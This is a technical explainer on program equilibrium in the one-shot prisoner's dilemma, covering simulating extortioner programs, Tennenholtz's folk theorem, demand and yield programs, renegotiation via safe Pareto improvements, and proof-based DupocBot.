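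3[ε + (1 − ε)*q*] − *q* = 3ε + (2 − 3ε)*q*.

This increases with *q* if ε is below 2/3, so he does best by always cooperating. The same limit appears in Oesterheld's later note, where two FairBots form a program equilibrium for any ε up to 2/3. Only one of them needs a positive ε, because the chain of simulations ends if either program sometimes stops simulating.

The simulated move and the opponent's real move come from separate runs with separate random draws, so they may differ. The calculation requires only that the probability *q* be the same in both runs, because expected payoffs in the donation game depend only on how often each player cooperates.

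FairBot is a one-shot version of tit for tat. The move it makes without simulating corresponds to the first round, the simulated move to the opponent's last move, and the probability ε to the chance that the repeated game ends after any given round. Oesterheld generalised this by translating any strategy that has a fixed first move and afterwards responds only to the opponent's last move into a program for the one-shot game. He proved that the program inherits properties of the strategy.

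One of these properties is how much an opponent can exploit it. Against someone who always defects, tit for tat loses 1 in the first round and the opponent gains 3, then both get 0. If the game lasts ten rounds on average, tit for tat gets −0.1 per round and the opponent gets 0.3. A single game between FairBot with ε = 0.1 and a program that always defects gives the same expected payoffs.

The translation leaves out strategies that use more of the history. Filan's example was win-stay, lose-shift, which repeats the player's own last move if the opponent cooperated and switches if he defected. A program would have to simulate both players to apply that rule, and two simulations are usually too many. Cooper and colleagues calculate that if each program runs two simulations whenever it doesn't stop at once, new simulations start faster than old ones end. With ε = 0.1, the process has at most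 a 1/9 chance of ever finishing.

### The simulating extortioner

The extortionate strategy (0.6, 0, 0.6, 0) depends only on the opponent's last move, so Oesterheld's translation applies to it. The strategy (0.8, 0.5, 0.3, 0) enforces the same ratio in the repeated game, but it also depends on the extortioner's own last move, so it can't be translated this way. We derived the program and proof below from the translation and the repeated-game formula.

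```
Extortioner(opponent):
    with probability ε: defect
    otherwise: run the opponent on Extortioner's source code
        if it defects: defect
        if it cooperates: cooperate with probability 0.6/(1 − ε),
                          and otherwise defect
```

If the opponent cooperates with probability *q* against this program, the extortioner cooperates with probability

(1 − ε) × *q* × 0.6/(1 − ε) = 0.6*q*.

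As in the repeated game, this gives her 2.4*q* and him 0.8*q*, a ratio of 3 whatever *q* is.

| Opponent's program | His chance of cooperating | Her chance of cooperating | Her expected payoff | His expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 1 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| Flips a fair coin | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Cooperates one time in ten | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| CliqueBot, or any program that defects against her | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

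The proof makes no assumption about how the opponent's program arrives at *q*. The program might compare texts, search for a proof or run a simulation of its own. It receives the extortioner's source code as input in both the real game and her simulation, so its chance of cooperating is the same in each.

The program needs the same two adjustments as Ichinose and Masuda's extortioner in a repeated game of random length. It defects when it doesn't simulate, just as the extortioner defects in the first round. It also divides 0.6 by 1 − ε, just as the extortioner divides by the probability that the game continues.

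For a donation game with any benefit *b* and cost *c*, let *f* be the fraction of his cooperation that she returns. She earns (*b* − *fc*)*q* and he earns (*fb* − *c*)*q*. Setting the first equal to χ times the second gives

*f* = (*b* + χ*c*)/(χ*b* + *c*).

The program does this by cooperating with probability *f*/(1 − ε) when its simulated opponent cooperates. This probability can't exceed 1, so *f* is at most 1 − ε. Milder extortion requires her to return more cooperation, so grounding rules out extortion factors close to 1. With a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, the smallest factor she can enforce is (2 + ε)/(2 − 3ε).

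| Chance ε of not simulating | Average number of simulations if the opponent runs her program in return | Smallest extortion factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99 | 1.02 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 1.24 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 1.57 |
| 0.4 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 5 |

(The middle column assumes the opponent uses the same ε and runs one simulation unless he stops at once.) These are the limits for a repeated game that ends after each round with probability ε. If she knew her opponent would never simulate her, she could set ε to zero and choose any factor.

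FairBot misses exact fairness by the same amount, in the other direction. With ε = 0.1, if its opponent cooperates with probability *q*, FairBot's payoff falls 2.1(1 − *q*) short of the mutual-cooperation payoff of 2, and its opponent's falls 1.7(1 − *q*) short. The ratio of these shortfalls is 1.24, so FairBot is slightly generous, in the same sense as the generous strategies in Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski's experiment. No program that simulates a single move, and sometimes skips the simulation, can keep the two players' chances of cooperating exactly equal against every opponent. To match a constant defector, it would have to defect whenever it skipped the simulation, and then it would cooperate less often than a constant cooperator.

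Full cooperation is the opponent's best reply to the extortioner, but the two programs need not be an equilibrium. If the opponent submits a program that always cooperates, the extortioner would earn 3 instead of 2.4 by submitting one that always defects. She enforces the ratio by committing to a program that is not her best reply to his. His program can read hers before it moves, but he has to write his program without having seen hers. He may therefore prefer a program, such as FairBot, that treats extortioners differently from others.

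### When cooperation doesn't have a fixed cost

Extortion by a single simulation relies on the fact that cooperating in the donation game lowers a player's own payoff by a fixed amount. With Press and Dyson's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, that amount varies with the opponent's move, so the extortioner's expected payoff also depends on how often both players cooperate.

Consider first an opponent whose program does not simulate hers. He cooperates with probability *q* and she with probability *p*, independently. Her gain over mutual defection is 4*q* − *p* − *pq*, and his is 4*p* − *q* − *pq*. For her gain to be χ times his, she needs

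*p* = *q*(χ + 4)/(4χ + 1 − (χ − 1)*q*).

With χ = 3, this is 7*q*/(13 − 2*q*), which equals 7/11 against an opponent who always cooperates and 0 against one who always defects, but is not linear in *q*. If a program bases its choice on one simulated move, its probability of cooperating must be linear in *q*, because it is a weighted average of the program's responses to the two possible moves. If she cooperated with probability 7*q*/11, an opponent who cooperated half the time would face a ratio of about 2.5 instead of 3.

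If the rules let programs output probabilities, one simulation of this opponent would reveal *q* itself, and she could calculate the formula. DiGiovanni and Clifton assume this in a construction that Cooper and colleagues compare with their own. If she sees only moves, she can get the same result by sometimes taking another sample:

```
RepeatedSampler(opponent):
    run the opponent on RepeatedSampler's source code
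    if it defects: defect
    if it cooperates:
        with probability (χ + 4)/(4χ + 1): cooperate
        with probability (χ − 1)/(4χ + 1): start again
        otherwise: defect
```

For χ = 3, the probabilities after a simulated cooperation are 7/13 for cooperating, 2/13 for starting again and 4/13 for defecting. Starting again gives her the same chance *p* of eventually cooperating as she had at the outset, so

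*p* = *q*(7/13 + 2*p*/13),

which rearranges to the required 7*q*/(13 − 2*q*). Against full cooperation, *p* is 7/11. She then earns 41/11, or about 3.73, and he earns 21/11, or about 1.91, which are the scores in Press and Dyson's example. His payoff rises with *q* all the way to 1, so full cooperation is again his best reply.

The second sample replaces the extortioner's memory of her own last move. In the repeated game, the strong extortioner from the German experiment played (9/13, 0, 7/13, 0). After her opponent cooperated, she cooperated with probability 9/13 if she had also cooperated and 7/13 if she had defected. The difference, 2/13, is the probability that the program starts again. When it does, it works out whether it would have cooperated before and adds the result to its chance of cooperating now.

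Against an opponent who always cooperates, this program runs 13/11 simulations on average. That is harmless if he doesn't simulate her, but if each of his runs also starts a run of her program, the average number of new runs exceeds one and the process may never stop. She can prevent this by adding a grounding step, in which she defects with probability ε before taking any sample, and raising the 7/13 to 7/(13(1 − ε)) to compensate. The formula for *p* stays the same. For any ε between 2/13 and 4/11 (roughly 0.15 to 0.36), she runs at most one simulation on average and all the probabilities remain valid. Her program then stops with probability 1 against any opponent that runs it at most once. We derived both this version and the ungrounded one ourselves.

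### Simulating a whole repeated game

Repeated sampling is designed for one family of strategies. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer found a general method that lets a program respond to the whole history of a simulated repeated game. Simulations can multiply, and the method solves this by making them all stop at the same point.

Both programs receive the same list of random numbers between 0 and 1 as input. A program using this method counts the numbers before the first one below ε and simulates that many earlier rounds. To simulate a round, it runs both players' programs on the list with some numbers removed from the start. The simulated programs reach the number below ε sooner, so they have fewer rounds to simulate. A program whose list begins with a number below ε makes its first move without simulating anything.

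Suppose ε is 0.1 and the list begins 0.62, 0.35, 0.04. The third number is the first below 0.1, so there are two earlier rounds. The program runs both players on the list starting at 0.04 to get their moves in round one, then on the list starting at 0.35 to get their moves in round two. Finally, it uses its strategy to choose its own move, as if in round three. If the opponent's program follows the same scheme, it has the same list and reconstructs the same two rounds.

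Cooper and colleagues show that if two such programs both have an ε below 1/2 and don't store the results of their calls, their expected running time is infinite, even though they stop with probability 1. The number of calls at least doubles with each additional round, while the chance of needing that round falls only by a factor of 1 − ε. But most of these calls repeat earlier ones. If the programs store the results, the expected running time is finite and grows only as a power of 1/ε, provided that the strategies are quick to compute.

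Their Theorem 6 compares the one-shot game with a repeated game that ends after each round with probability ε. Each player's expected payoff in the one-shot game equals ε times their expected total payoff over all rounds of the repeated game. This is because the real moves are distributed like the moves in the last round of the repeated game. Whatever has happened so far, the current round is the last one with probability ε, so the expected payoff in the last round is ε times the expected total.

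One of the programs in the theorem can be of any kind, as long as the programs stop when they play each other. This matters for extortion because, with two players, only the extortioner's program needs to follow the scheme. Cooper and colleagues also give conditions that guarantee the programs stop. For instance, the other program must not run itself, and it may remove only a limited number of entries from the list it passes on.

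Ichinose and Masuda showed which zero-determinant strategies enforce their line exactly in a repeated game of random length. By Theorem 6, the corresponding programs enforce the same lines in a single encounter. This covers strategies that depend on the extortioner's own last move and prisoner's dilemmas in which the cost of cooperating varies. The same limits on the extortion factor apply, with 1 − ε in place of the probability that the game continues.

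The opponent sees the random numbers that the extortioner uses for her choices, so if he knows her strategy and the history, he can work out her current move before choosing his own. He could, for example, defect whenever she is about to cooperate. This doesn't help him against a zero-determinant strategy, because the averaging proof depends only on her chance of cooperating in the next round after each possible outcome of this one. Her next choice uses a fresh random number, which a program simulating the current round doesn't receive.

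### Opponents that hide their move

In this setting each program also has a private source of random numbers. A simulation that uses the extortioner's private numbers, or fresh ones, may not produce the move that the opponent will make with its own.

Oesterheld explained to Filan why private randomness can matter. Suppose a thief picks one of 20 resources at random to steal, and the others can stop him only by guarding that one. If his choice is private, they can't predict it by simulating him. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer's programs therefore ignore the opponent's move in a simulated round if his program used private random numbers to make it, and the history shows a special mark in its place. The strategy can then punish him for using them.

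The extortioner needs a response to this mark. If she treated it as cooperation, the opponent could consult a private number, ignore its value and always defect. With χ = 3, he would then earn 1.8 and she would lose 0.6. If she treats it as defection, hiding his move never helps him. Defecting in secret has the same effect as defecting openly, and if he cooperates in secret, he loses 1 and gets nothing in return.

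But the exact ratio no longer holds for every opponent. Let *H* be the fraction of rounds in which he cooperates while hiding his move. These rounds cost him *H* and give her an extra 3*H*, and she returns nothing for them. In the donation game with χ = 3, their expected payoffs *x* and *y* then satisfy

*x* = 3*y* + 6*H*.

If he decides every move with a private coin, *H* is 0.5, so he loses 0.5 and she gains 1.5. Her payoff is therefore at least three times his, and exactly three times his if he never cooperates in secret. The corresponding inequality holds in every prisoner's dilemma, because switching from defection to cooperation always lowers a player's own payoff and raises the other player's. Under Theorem 6, the opponent therefore still has an incentive to cooperate openly, but the payoffs are guaranteed to fall exactly on the line only if he doesn't cooperate in secret. We also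 derived this consequence for extortion ourselves.

The donation game allows a simpler solution that needs no shared list. Cooper and colleagues consider programs that each use their own list and pass shortened versions of it to the programs they simulate. The two programs then simulate different histories, but this doesn't matter in the donation game, because each player's expected payoff is the sum of one part that depends on her own move and another that depends on her opponent's. In an appendix, Cooper and colleagues prove that the link to the repeated game still holds for all games with this property.

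The opponent then cannot hide his move, because the extortioner supplies all the random numbers for her simulation of him. The zero-determinant strategies of the repeated donation game carry over with their exact ratios, within the same limits on ε. For example, the strategy (0.8, 0.5, 0.3, 0) becomes (0.89, 0.56, 0.33, 0) when ε is 0.1. The converted strategy has no advantage over the simulating extortioner, which enforces the same ratio with a single simulation.

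With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, separate lists do cause a problem, because the players' moves are correlated in each simulated history but not in the real encounter. The extortioner then needs either a shared list or the repeated sampler, which avoids this correlation by drawing separate samples.

### Luck, time limits and detection

All these ratios compare expected payoffs, and no single encounter produces them. If an opponent always cooperates against the simulating extortioner, both players get 2 with probability 0.6, and otherwise the extortioner gets 3 and he gets −1. His average is 0.8, but he has a 40% chance of doing worse than if both had defected. If the payoffs are money, someone who minds losing a euro more than three times as much as he enjoys winning one would rather defect. This risk averages out over the rounds of a long repeated game, but in one-shot play it does so only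 over many separate encounters.

Whether the opponent's program must stop depends on the rules. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer leave the payoffs undefined if the programs run forever. If running forever counts as defection, as Oesterheld allows, the simulating extortioner still enforces her ratio. If her simulation of him never ends, her program doesn't either, so she defects by default. She therefore cooperates only after a simulated run that ends in cooperation, and such runs have the same probability *q* as his real cooperation. If the rules instead disqualify programs that take too long, a slow opponent could get her disqualified.

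Her program also relies on his behaving the same way in the simulation as in the real game. If his program could tell the two apart, it could cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real game. She would then cooperate with probability 0.6 and lose 0.6 on average, while he would gain 1.8, more than twice what extortion leaves him. This is impossible in the formal game, because a simulated program gets the same kind of input as a real one. On an actual computer, his program might be able to detect the simulation from the time, the available memory or the record of which program called it.

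Even with a shared list of random numbers, a program can sometimes tell that it isn't being simulated if the list is finite. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the players could produce such a list by including random seeds in their programs and combining them. But seeds of a fixed length can generate only a limited number of lists, so there is a maximum number of earlier rounds that any program could have to simulate. A program that has to simulate this maximum can't be inside another program's simulation, so it can defect without being seen. Cooper and colleagues expect this opportunity to be hard to exploit when the seeds are long, because working out all the possible lists would take a great deal of computation, and the possible gain shrinks to zero as the seeds get longer.

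## A program that states its demand outright

The simulating extortioner gets its 3-to-1 split by running the opponent's program and returning 60% of the cooperation it finds. A programmer can aim for the same split without simulation by writing her terms into her program and having it defect against any program that doesn't accept them. A theorem in Tennenholtz's paper shows which terms, including very unequal ones, can hold in equilibrium.

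### The folk theorem for programs

A player's *threat point* is the lowest payoff the others can hold her to when she responds as well as she can. In the donation game it is 0, because the opponent can always defect, and her best response is then to defect too. A pair of payoffs is *individually rational* if it gives each player at least her threat point, and *feasible* if some pair of cooperation probabilities produces it. Tennenholtz proved that the payoff pairs possible in a program equilibrium are exactly those that are both feasible and individually rational. Game theorists call this a folk theorem, after a similar result for repeated games that was widely known before anyone published it.

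The proof extends CliqueBot. All players submit the same text, which lists a move, or a probability of each move, for every player. It also lists the moves the others can use to hold each player to her threat point. The program compares the other player's text with its own. If the two match, it makes the move listed for the player it is acting for, so identical programs can behave differently. If they don't match, it punishes the player who submitted a different text. She then gets at most her threat point, which is no more than the agreed payoff, so she gains nothing by deviating.

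No equilibrium can give a player less than her threat point. In the donation game, for instance, she can always submit a program that defects, which guarantees her at least 0.

If the players cooperate with probabilities *p* and *q*, their payoffs are 3*q* − *p* and 3*p* − *q*. Neither payoff is negative as long as each player cooperates at least a third as often as the other, so every such pair of probabilities is an equilibrium outcome. These outcomes include mutual defection and mutual cooperation. The most a player can get in any of them is 2.67, which leaves the other player with 0.

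### A demand for 60% against 100%

In February 2026, Oesterheld gave Filan an example of an unequal equilibrium in which one player cooperates 60% of the time and the other always cooperates. In their version of the game, each player either takes 1 for himself or gives 3 to the other, so each gets 1 if both defect. In the equilibrium, the first player gets 3.4 on average and the second gets 1.8. These are 2.4 and 0.8 more than they would get from mutual defection, which is the outcome of extortion with χ = 3.

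The second player keeps cooperating because the first player's program would otherwise always defect.

Tennenholtz's construction assigns the roles by player number, so both players must already agree on who gets the larger share. To turn the agreement into a demand, we can let each programmer choose a role:

```
Bargain(opponent), with ROLE set to "demand" or "yield":
    if the opponent's text differs in anything except ROLE: defect
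    if this ROLE is "yield": cooperate
    if the opponent's ROLE is "yield": cooperate with probability 0.6
    otherwise: defect
```

With its role set to "demand", this is a demand program. If she submits it and he submits the yielding version, she gets 2.4 and he gets 0.8. He can't improve on that, because her program defects against anything else he might submit. She can't improve on it either. If she submits a program that always defects, his program finds a different text and defects too, so her payoff falls from 2.4 to 0. (This program is a variation on Tennenholtz's and does not appear in his paper.)

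The yielding program therefore limits how much she can take. If her opponent cooperated unconditionally, she would do better to submit a program that always defects. An opponent who accepts 0.8 but refuses anything worse removes that incentive, which makes the unequal split an equilibrium.

Programs can also sustain such an equilibrium without checking that their text matches. Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem for programs that simulate a repeated game using a shared list of random numbers. These programs can support any feasible payoffs strictly above both threat points, including 2.4 and 0.8. Cooper and colleagues prove a similar theorem without the shared list for games with additive payoffs, like the donation game. For games in general, they show that simulation without the shared list can't support every payoff pair that Tennenholtz's theorem allows.

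### A step instead of a slope

The simulating extortioner rewards any increase in cooperation. An opponent that cooperates one percentage point more often loses 0.01 and gets 0.018 back, however much it was cooperating before. The demand program gives no reward until its opponent meets every term. A program that always cooperates but has the wrong text gets −1, the worst payoff in the game, while the demand program gets 3.

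Judging the opponent by his behaviour would avoid this problem, but it can still produce a step. Suppose the extortioner runs his program *k* times, cooperates with probability 0.6 if it cooperates every time, and defects otherwise. If his program cooperates with probability *q*, she cooperates with probability 0.6*q*^*k*, and he earns 1.8*q*^*k* − *q*. Her probability of cooperating follows the simulating extortioner's straight line when *k* = 1 and approaches a step at full cooperation as *k* grows. The table gives his expected payoff, assuming that his program doesn't simulate hers.

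| His chance of cooperating | One run | Two runs | Five runs | Strict demand for full cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.20 | −0.14 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | −0.05 | −0.44 | −0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.26 | −0.32 | −0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.16 | −0.90 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Two runs are enough to stop a gradual learner who starts by always defecting. His payoff falls until he cooperates 28% of the time, and he breaks even only at 56%, or at 86% with five runs. Such a learner, like Press and Dyson's "evolutionary" player, would climb the simulating extortioner's slope to full cooperation, but faced with a step he would keep defecting, and the extortioner would get nothing. A player who understands the condition can go straight to full cooperation and earn 0.8 in either case.

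Oesterheld told Filan that it is unclear how harshly a program should treat small departures from full cooperation, such as an opponent who cooperates 95% of the time. The simulating extortioner would leave this opponent with 0.76, and a strict demand for full cooperation would leave him with −0.95. A demander could tolerate small departures by asking for only 90% cooperation, but a well-informed opponent would then cooperate exactly 90% of the time. He would earn 0.9 instead of 0.8, and she would earn 2.1 instead of 2.4.

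A program that only compares text needs no simulations and no grounding probability ε, so it can demand splits close to equality that the simulating extortioner can't enforce. It is also easy to adapt to other prisoner's dilemmas. With Press and Dyson's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, replacing 0.6 with 7/11 gives the same ratio of gains. But the program gets that ratio only from opponents who comply, whereas the simulating extortioner gets it from everyone.

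### What changes when the demand is visible

In repeated play, the victim has to infer the extortioner's rule from her moves, which can take hundreds of rounds, as in Wang and colleagues' experiment. A program that can read the demand in its opponent's code learns the terms before either player moves. The extortioner has a reason to write her demand plainly, because her opponent has to understand it to comply with it.

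Visible code also makes the threat credible. If he refuses, her program will defect even though this lowers her payoff by 2.4. He can see that it contains no instruction to relent, so he has no reason to hold out for a better offer, as he might in repeated play. Macé and colleagues, in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, point out that this transparency may make aggressive commitments more attractive, but that it also lets players verify each other's cooperative commitments.

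Visible demands are also easy to compare. Someone who could choose a partner would see that one program returns 60% of his cooperation and another returns all of it. Even with a single opponent, his program can check the offer against a minimum he set in advance and refuse if it is too low.

But he has to choose that minimum before he sees her program, so he must guess what it will demand. She also has to guess which demands his program will accept.

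### Two demands at once

Suppose both players use the program above and choose their roles independently. The payoffs are these (hers first):

| | He yields | He demands |
|---|---|---|
| **She yields** | 2, 2 | 0.8, 2.4 |
| **She demands** | 2.4, 0.8 | 0, 0 |

If both programs make demands, neither faces an opponent that yields, so both defect. No other pair of programs could have satisfied both demands, because if she gets 2.4, he can get at most 0.8, and each further 0.1 she gets lowers his maximum by at least 0.3.

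The choice of role is a game of Chicken, in which each player wants to demand if the other yields but to yield if the other demands. Demanding earns her 0.4 more than yielding if he yields and 0.8 less if he demands, so she should demand if she thinks the chance that he will demand is below one third. If each player demands with probability one third, neither can do better by changing strategy, and they average 1.6 each, although one time in nine both demand and get nothing.

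Either player can be the extortioner in equilibrium. Equal division is also an equilibrium, if both submit CliqueBot, and so is mutual defection. Two yielding programs are not an equilibrium, because either player could gain 0.4 by demanding instead. Tennenholtz's theorem doesn't distinguish among these equilibria, so it doesn't show who will extort whom, or whether anyone will. If one player could submit a demanding program first and show it to the other, the other would do best to yield, but the players submit simultaneously, so neither has this advantage.

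Two programs can make incompatible demands even when both were chosen carefully. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) describes two people whose AI assistants have to agree on a meeting time. Each person has a favourite slot worth 3 to her and 1 to the other, a third slot is worth 1 to each, and no meeting is worth 0. Suppose each person expects the other's program to demand its owner's favourite slot, but to accept a different slot when it faces a program that never changes its demand. Given this belief, each person's best response is to submit a program that always demands her own favourite. If both do so, they never meet.

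Making demands revocable, so that a program backs down when it meets an incompatible demand, may not prevent clashes. An opponent who expects a player to back down can exploit her by demanding more, so each player has a reason to make her own demand irrevocable (DiGiovanni 2026, *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*). DiGiovanni gives the example of two AI systems that each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource before either can check what the other has done.

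### Programs that renegotiate

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé propose that programs keep their demands but agree on what to do if the demands clash. Their proposal builds on the *safe Pareto improvement*, which Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2022). A safe Pareto improvement changes how players bargain so that each is at least as well off as before, whatever their original strategies were. For example, two countries about to fight over a territory could instead hold a lottery that gives each the same chance of getting the territory as it had of winning the war.

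A *renegotiation program* contains a default program, which may be a demand, and a rule that replaces bad outcomes with ones that are at least as good for both players. It works in three steps.

1. It checks whether the opponent's program is also a renegotiation program. If not, it runs its default against that program.
2. If so, it works out what would happen if the two defaults played each other.
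3. If both programs' rules replace that outcome with the same better one, it plays its part in the better outcome. Otherwise, it makes the move its default would have made.

Suppose both defaults demand 2.4 in the donation game, and both rules replace mutual defection with mutual cooperation. The programs detect that their defaults are incompatible and both cooperate, so each player gets 2 instead of 0.

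DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that adding renegotiation never lowers a player's expected payoff if she is certain that nobody will punish her for it. This means that unless the two programs renegotiate, her opponent's program must treat hers exactly as it would treat her default. The demand program above breaks this condition because it compares texts. It would defect against a yielding program with renegotiation code added, and the yielder would lose his 0.8. Players who want renegotiation to work must therefore write demands that ignore such additions.

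The players may also disagree about what should replace mutual defection. If her rule gives her 2.4 and him 0.8, while his gives them 2 each, the rules don't match and both programs defect. The players then have to bargain over how to renegotiate.

DiGiovanni and colleagues partly solve this by letting each program list a set of acceptable outcomes, which can depend on the opponent's program. If the two sets overlap, a fixed rule picks an outcome from the overlap that no other outcome in it improves on for both players. In the meeting example, each player could accept any outcome that gives the other at most 1, which is what the other would get by giving way completely. The third slot is the only outcome in both sets that gives each player 1, so they meet then. Each player still accepts her own favourite slot, in case the other's set includes it too.

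### What renegotiation guarantees

The general guarantee concerns *efficient* outcomes, which can't be improved for one player without making the other worse off. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that each player can expect at least the payoff of her least favourite efficient outcome. They assume that the players submit their programs independently, know each other's payoffs and can read each other's code. They also assume that players don't expect to be punished for accepting additional efficient outcomes, and that they accept them whenever doing so doesn't leave them worse off.

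This guarantee is valuable when a clash is worse than surrender. Macé and colleagues give the example of two countries dividing a territory worth 100. If they fail to agree, they fight a war that costs each of them 50. Each country's worst efficient outcome is to give up the whole territory and get 0, so renegotiation can save each of them 50.

In the donation game, the theorem guarantees each player no more than the 0 they already get when two demanders clash. An outcome is efficient there if at least one player always cooperates, and a player's worst efficient outcome is to cooperate alone and get −1. Even if we count only efficient outcomes that give both players at least 0, the guaranteed payoff is only 0. (This follows from the definition, but DiGiovanni and colleagues don't discuss the donation game.) The players can still renegotiate to something better, as in the example where each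 gets 2, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that they will.

More rounds of renegotiation don't fix this. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that in bargaining problems, players can improve on the outcome in every round and still finish barely above the guaranteed minimum. This can happen if each player expects the other to concede almost everything in the last round and so makes only tiny concessions.

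### Does renegotiation remove the incentive to demand more?

For any fixed pair of demands, renegotiation makes neither player worse off. But the players choose their demands knowing that they will lose less if those demands clash. DiGiovanni compares this to moral hazard, the tendency of people with insurance to take more risks.

The effect can be strong in the donation game. Suppose the players can still demand 2.4 or yield, but renegotiation now gives each a fallback payoff if both demand.

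| Fallback for each player | When demanding pays better than yielding |
|---|---|
| 0 (no renegotiation) | If the chance that the opponent demands is below 1/3 |
| 0.4 | If that chance is below 1/2 |
| 0.8 | If there is any chance that the opponent yields |
| 1 | Always |

With a fallback of 1, each player does better by demanding, whatever the other does. Both therefore demand and get 1, although they would each get 2 if both yielded. The choice of what to demand is itself a prisoner's dilemma. The players do worse than the 1.6 they averaged without renegotiation, when each demanded a third of the time. A fallback of 2 would avoid this loss, since two demanders would then get as much as two yielders, but the players would have to agree on that fallback.

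DiGiovanni and colleagues limit the danger by having each player add only fallbacks that are no better for her opponent than giving in completely. If she demands 2.4 and he gives in, he gets 0.8, so she could offer him a fallback of 0.8 but not 1. He then gains nothing by demanding 2.4 himself if she is certain to demand it. But if she might yield, he still does better by demanding, because he gets 2.4 instead of 2 if she yields and the same 0.8 if she doesn't.

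DiGiovanni's research agenda considers two conditions that players might require of each other before they agree to renegotiate. The weaker one is that a player's demand must not depend on whether her opponent renegotiates. Players who submit their programs independently satisfy it automatically. But such a player might still demand 60% from everyone because she expects most opponents to renegotiate, even though she would have demanded only 50% from an opponent she knew would not. The stronger condition is that she must make the demand she would have made if she had known that her opponent would not renegotiate. DiGiovanni leaves open whether players need the stronger condition.

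The agenda also identifies a flaw in the 2024 program that uses sets of outcomes. The program offers its fallback to any opponent that renegotiates in the same way, however aggressively that opponent bargains, so the opponent has little to lose by bargaining harder. DiGiovanni suggests withholding the fallback from opponents that bargain harder, but has not yet formally confirmed that this works. Even then, a player who refuses to renegotiate might demand more from anyone whose program renegotiates, without checking how that program would respond.

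## Programs that refuse to be extorted

A player facing the simulating extortioner earns the most, 0.8, by submitting a program that always cooperates with it. Several well-known programs for the prisoner's dilemma instead end up at or near mutual defection with the extortioner. Their designers wanted programs that cooperate with each other without being exploited by defectors. They did not discuss extortion, so we derived the results below from the programs' definitions.

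### Copying the extortioner

The ε-grounded FairBot of Oesterheld cooperates outright with probability ε and otherwise copies the move it finds by simulating its opponent. Suppose it cooperates with the extortioner with probability *q*, and the extortioner cooperates with probability *p*. Then

*q* = ε + (1 − ε)*p* and *p* = 0.6*q*,

which gives *q* = ε/(0.4 + 0.6ε). With ε = 0.01, FairBot cooperates about 2.5% of the time and the extortioner about 1.5%. FairBot copies the cooperation it finds, the extortioner returns 60% of that, FairBot copies the smaller amount, and so on, until little remains except what FairBot's unconditional cooperation adds. Tit for tat and an extortioner drive each other to mutual defection in the repeated game for the same reason.

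The outcome depends on FairBot's ε but not on the extortioner's. The last column shows why a programmer would normally keep ε small.

| FairBot's ε | FairBot cooperates | Extortioner cooperates | FairBot's payoff | Extortioner's payoff | FairBot's payoff against a constant defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.5% | 1.5% | 0.02 | 0.06 | −0.01 |
| 0.1 | 22% | 13% | 0.17 | 0.52 | −0.1 |
| 0.3 | 52% | 31% | 0.41 | 1.24 | −0.3 |
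| 0.6 | 79% | 47% | 0.63 | 1.89 | −0.6 |

The extortioner still gets three times as much as FairBot in every row, but always less than the 2 she would get by cooperating fully.

### Requiring a proof of cooperation

In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) define a FairBot that looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates with it, instead of simulating the opponent. The proof must use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. FairBot cooperates if such a proof exists and defects otherwise. A search through all possible proofs might never end, so Critch and colleagues study a version that considers only proofs of up to *k* characters. They call it DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation", and Duclaux and colleagues call it DupocBot.

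Two DupocBots cooperate with each other if *k* is large enough. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other does, which seems to require an endless series of proofs about proofs. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what the two programs would do, around 95% wrongly guessed that the proof search would fail and both would defect.

DupocBot cooperates with a copy of itself because of Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955. Let P be the statement "DupocBot cooperates with DupocBot". If P has a proof, DupocBot finds it and cooperates, so P is true. Anyone who reads the code can prove this conditional. Löb's theorem says that whenever a system such as Peano arithmetic can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. So a proof of P exists, and both programs find it and cooperate.

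The theorem is surprising because one might expect a proof system to be able to prove, for every statement, that if the statement is provable, it is true. A system that could do this would prove its own consistency, which Gödel showed that no consistent system of this kind can do. Critch had earlier proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, and DupocBot relies on it. Barasz and colleagues show that the programs don't have to be identical, since two FairBots cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages or use somewhat different axioms.

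Suppose DupocBot plays the simulating extortioner, and let P be the statement "the extortioner cooperates with DupocBot". If P had a proof, DupocBot would cooperate, but the extortioner would then cooperate only 60% of the time, so P would not be reliably true. Since the axioms prove only true statements, P has no proof, and DupocBot defects. Löb's theorem doesn't yield a proof of P, because DupocBot's cooperation doesn't guarantee the extortioner's. The extortioner simulates DupocBot, finds that it defects, and defects too, so both get 0.

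A program that randomises can still be proved to cooperate. In his later note, Oesterheld treats such a program as one that reads a string of random bits, so the proof has to cover every possible string. He shows that DupocBot and the ε-grounded FairBot cooperate with each other. FairBot's random bits decide whether it cooperates outright or copies DupocBot, and it cooperates in both cases if DupocBot does. The extortioner fails the test because its random bits sometimes make it defect against an opponent who cooperates fully. A milder extortioner that returned 99% of its opponent's cooperation would also fail.

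Critch and colleagues also describe a program that looks only for a proof that *if* it cooperates, its opponent will too. The extortioner doesn't meet this weaker requirement either, because full cooperation guarantees only a 60% chance of cooperation in return.

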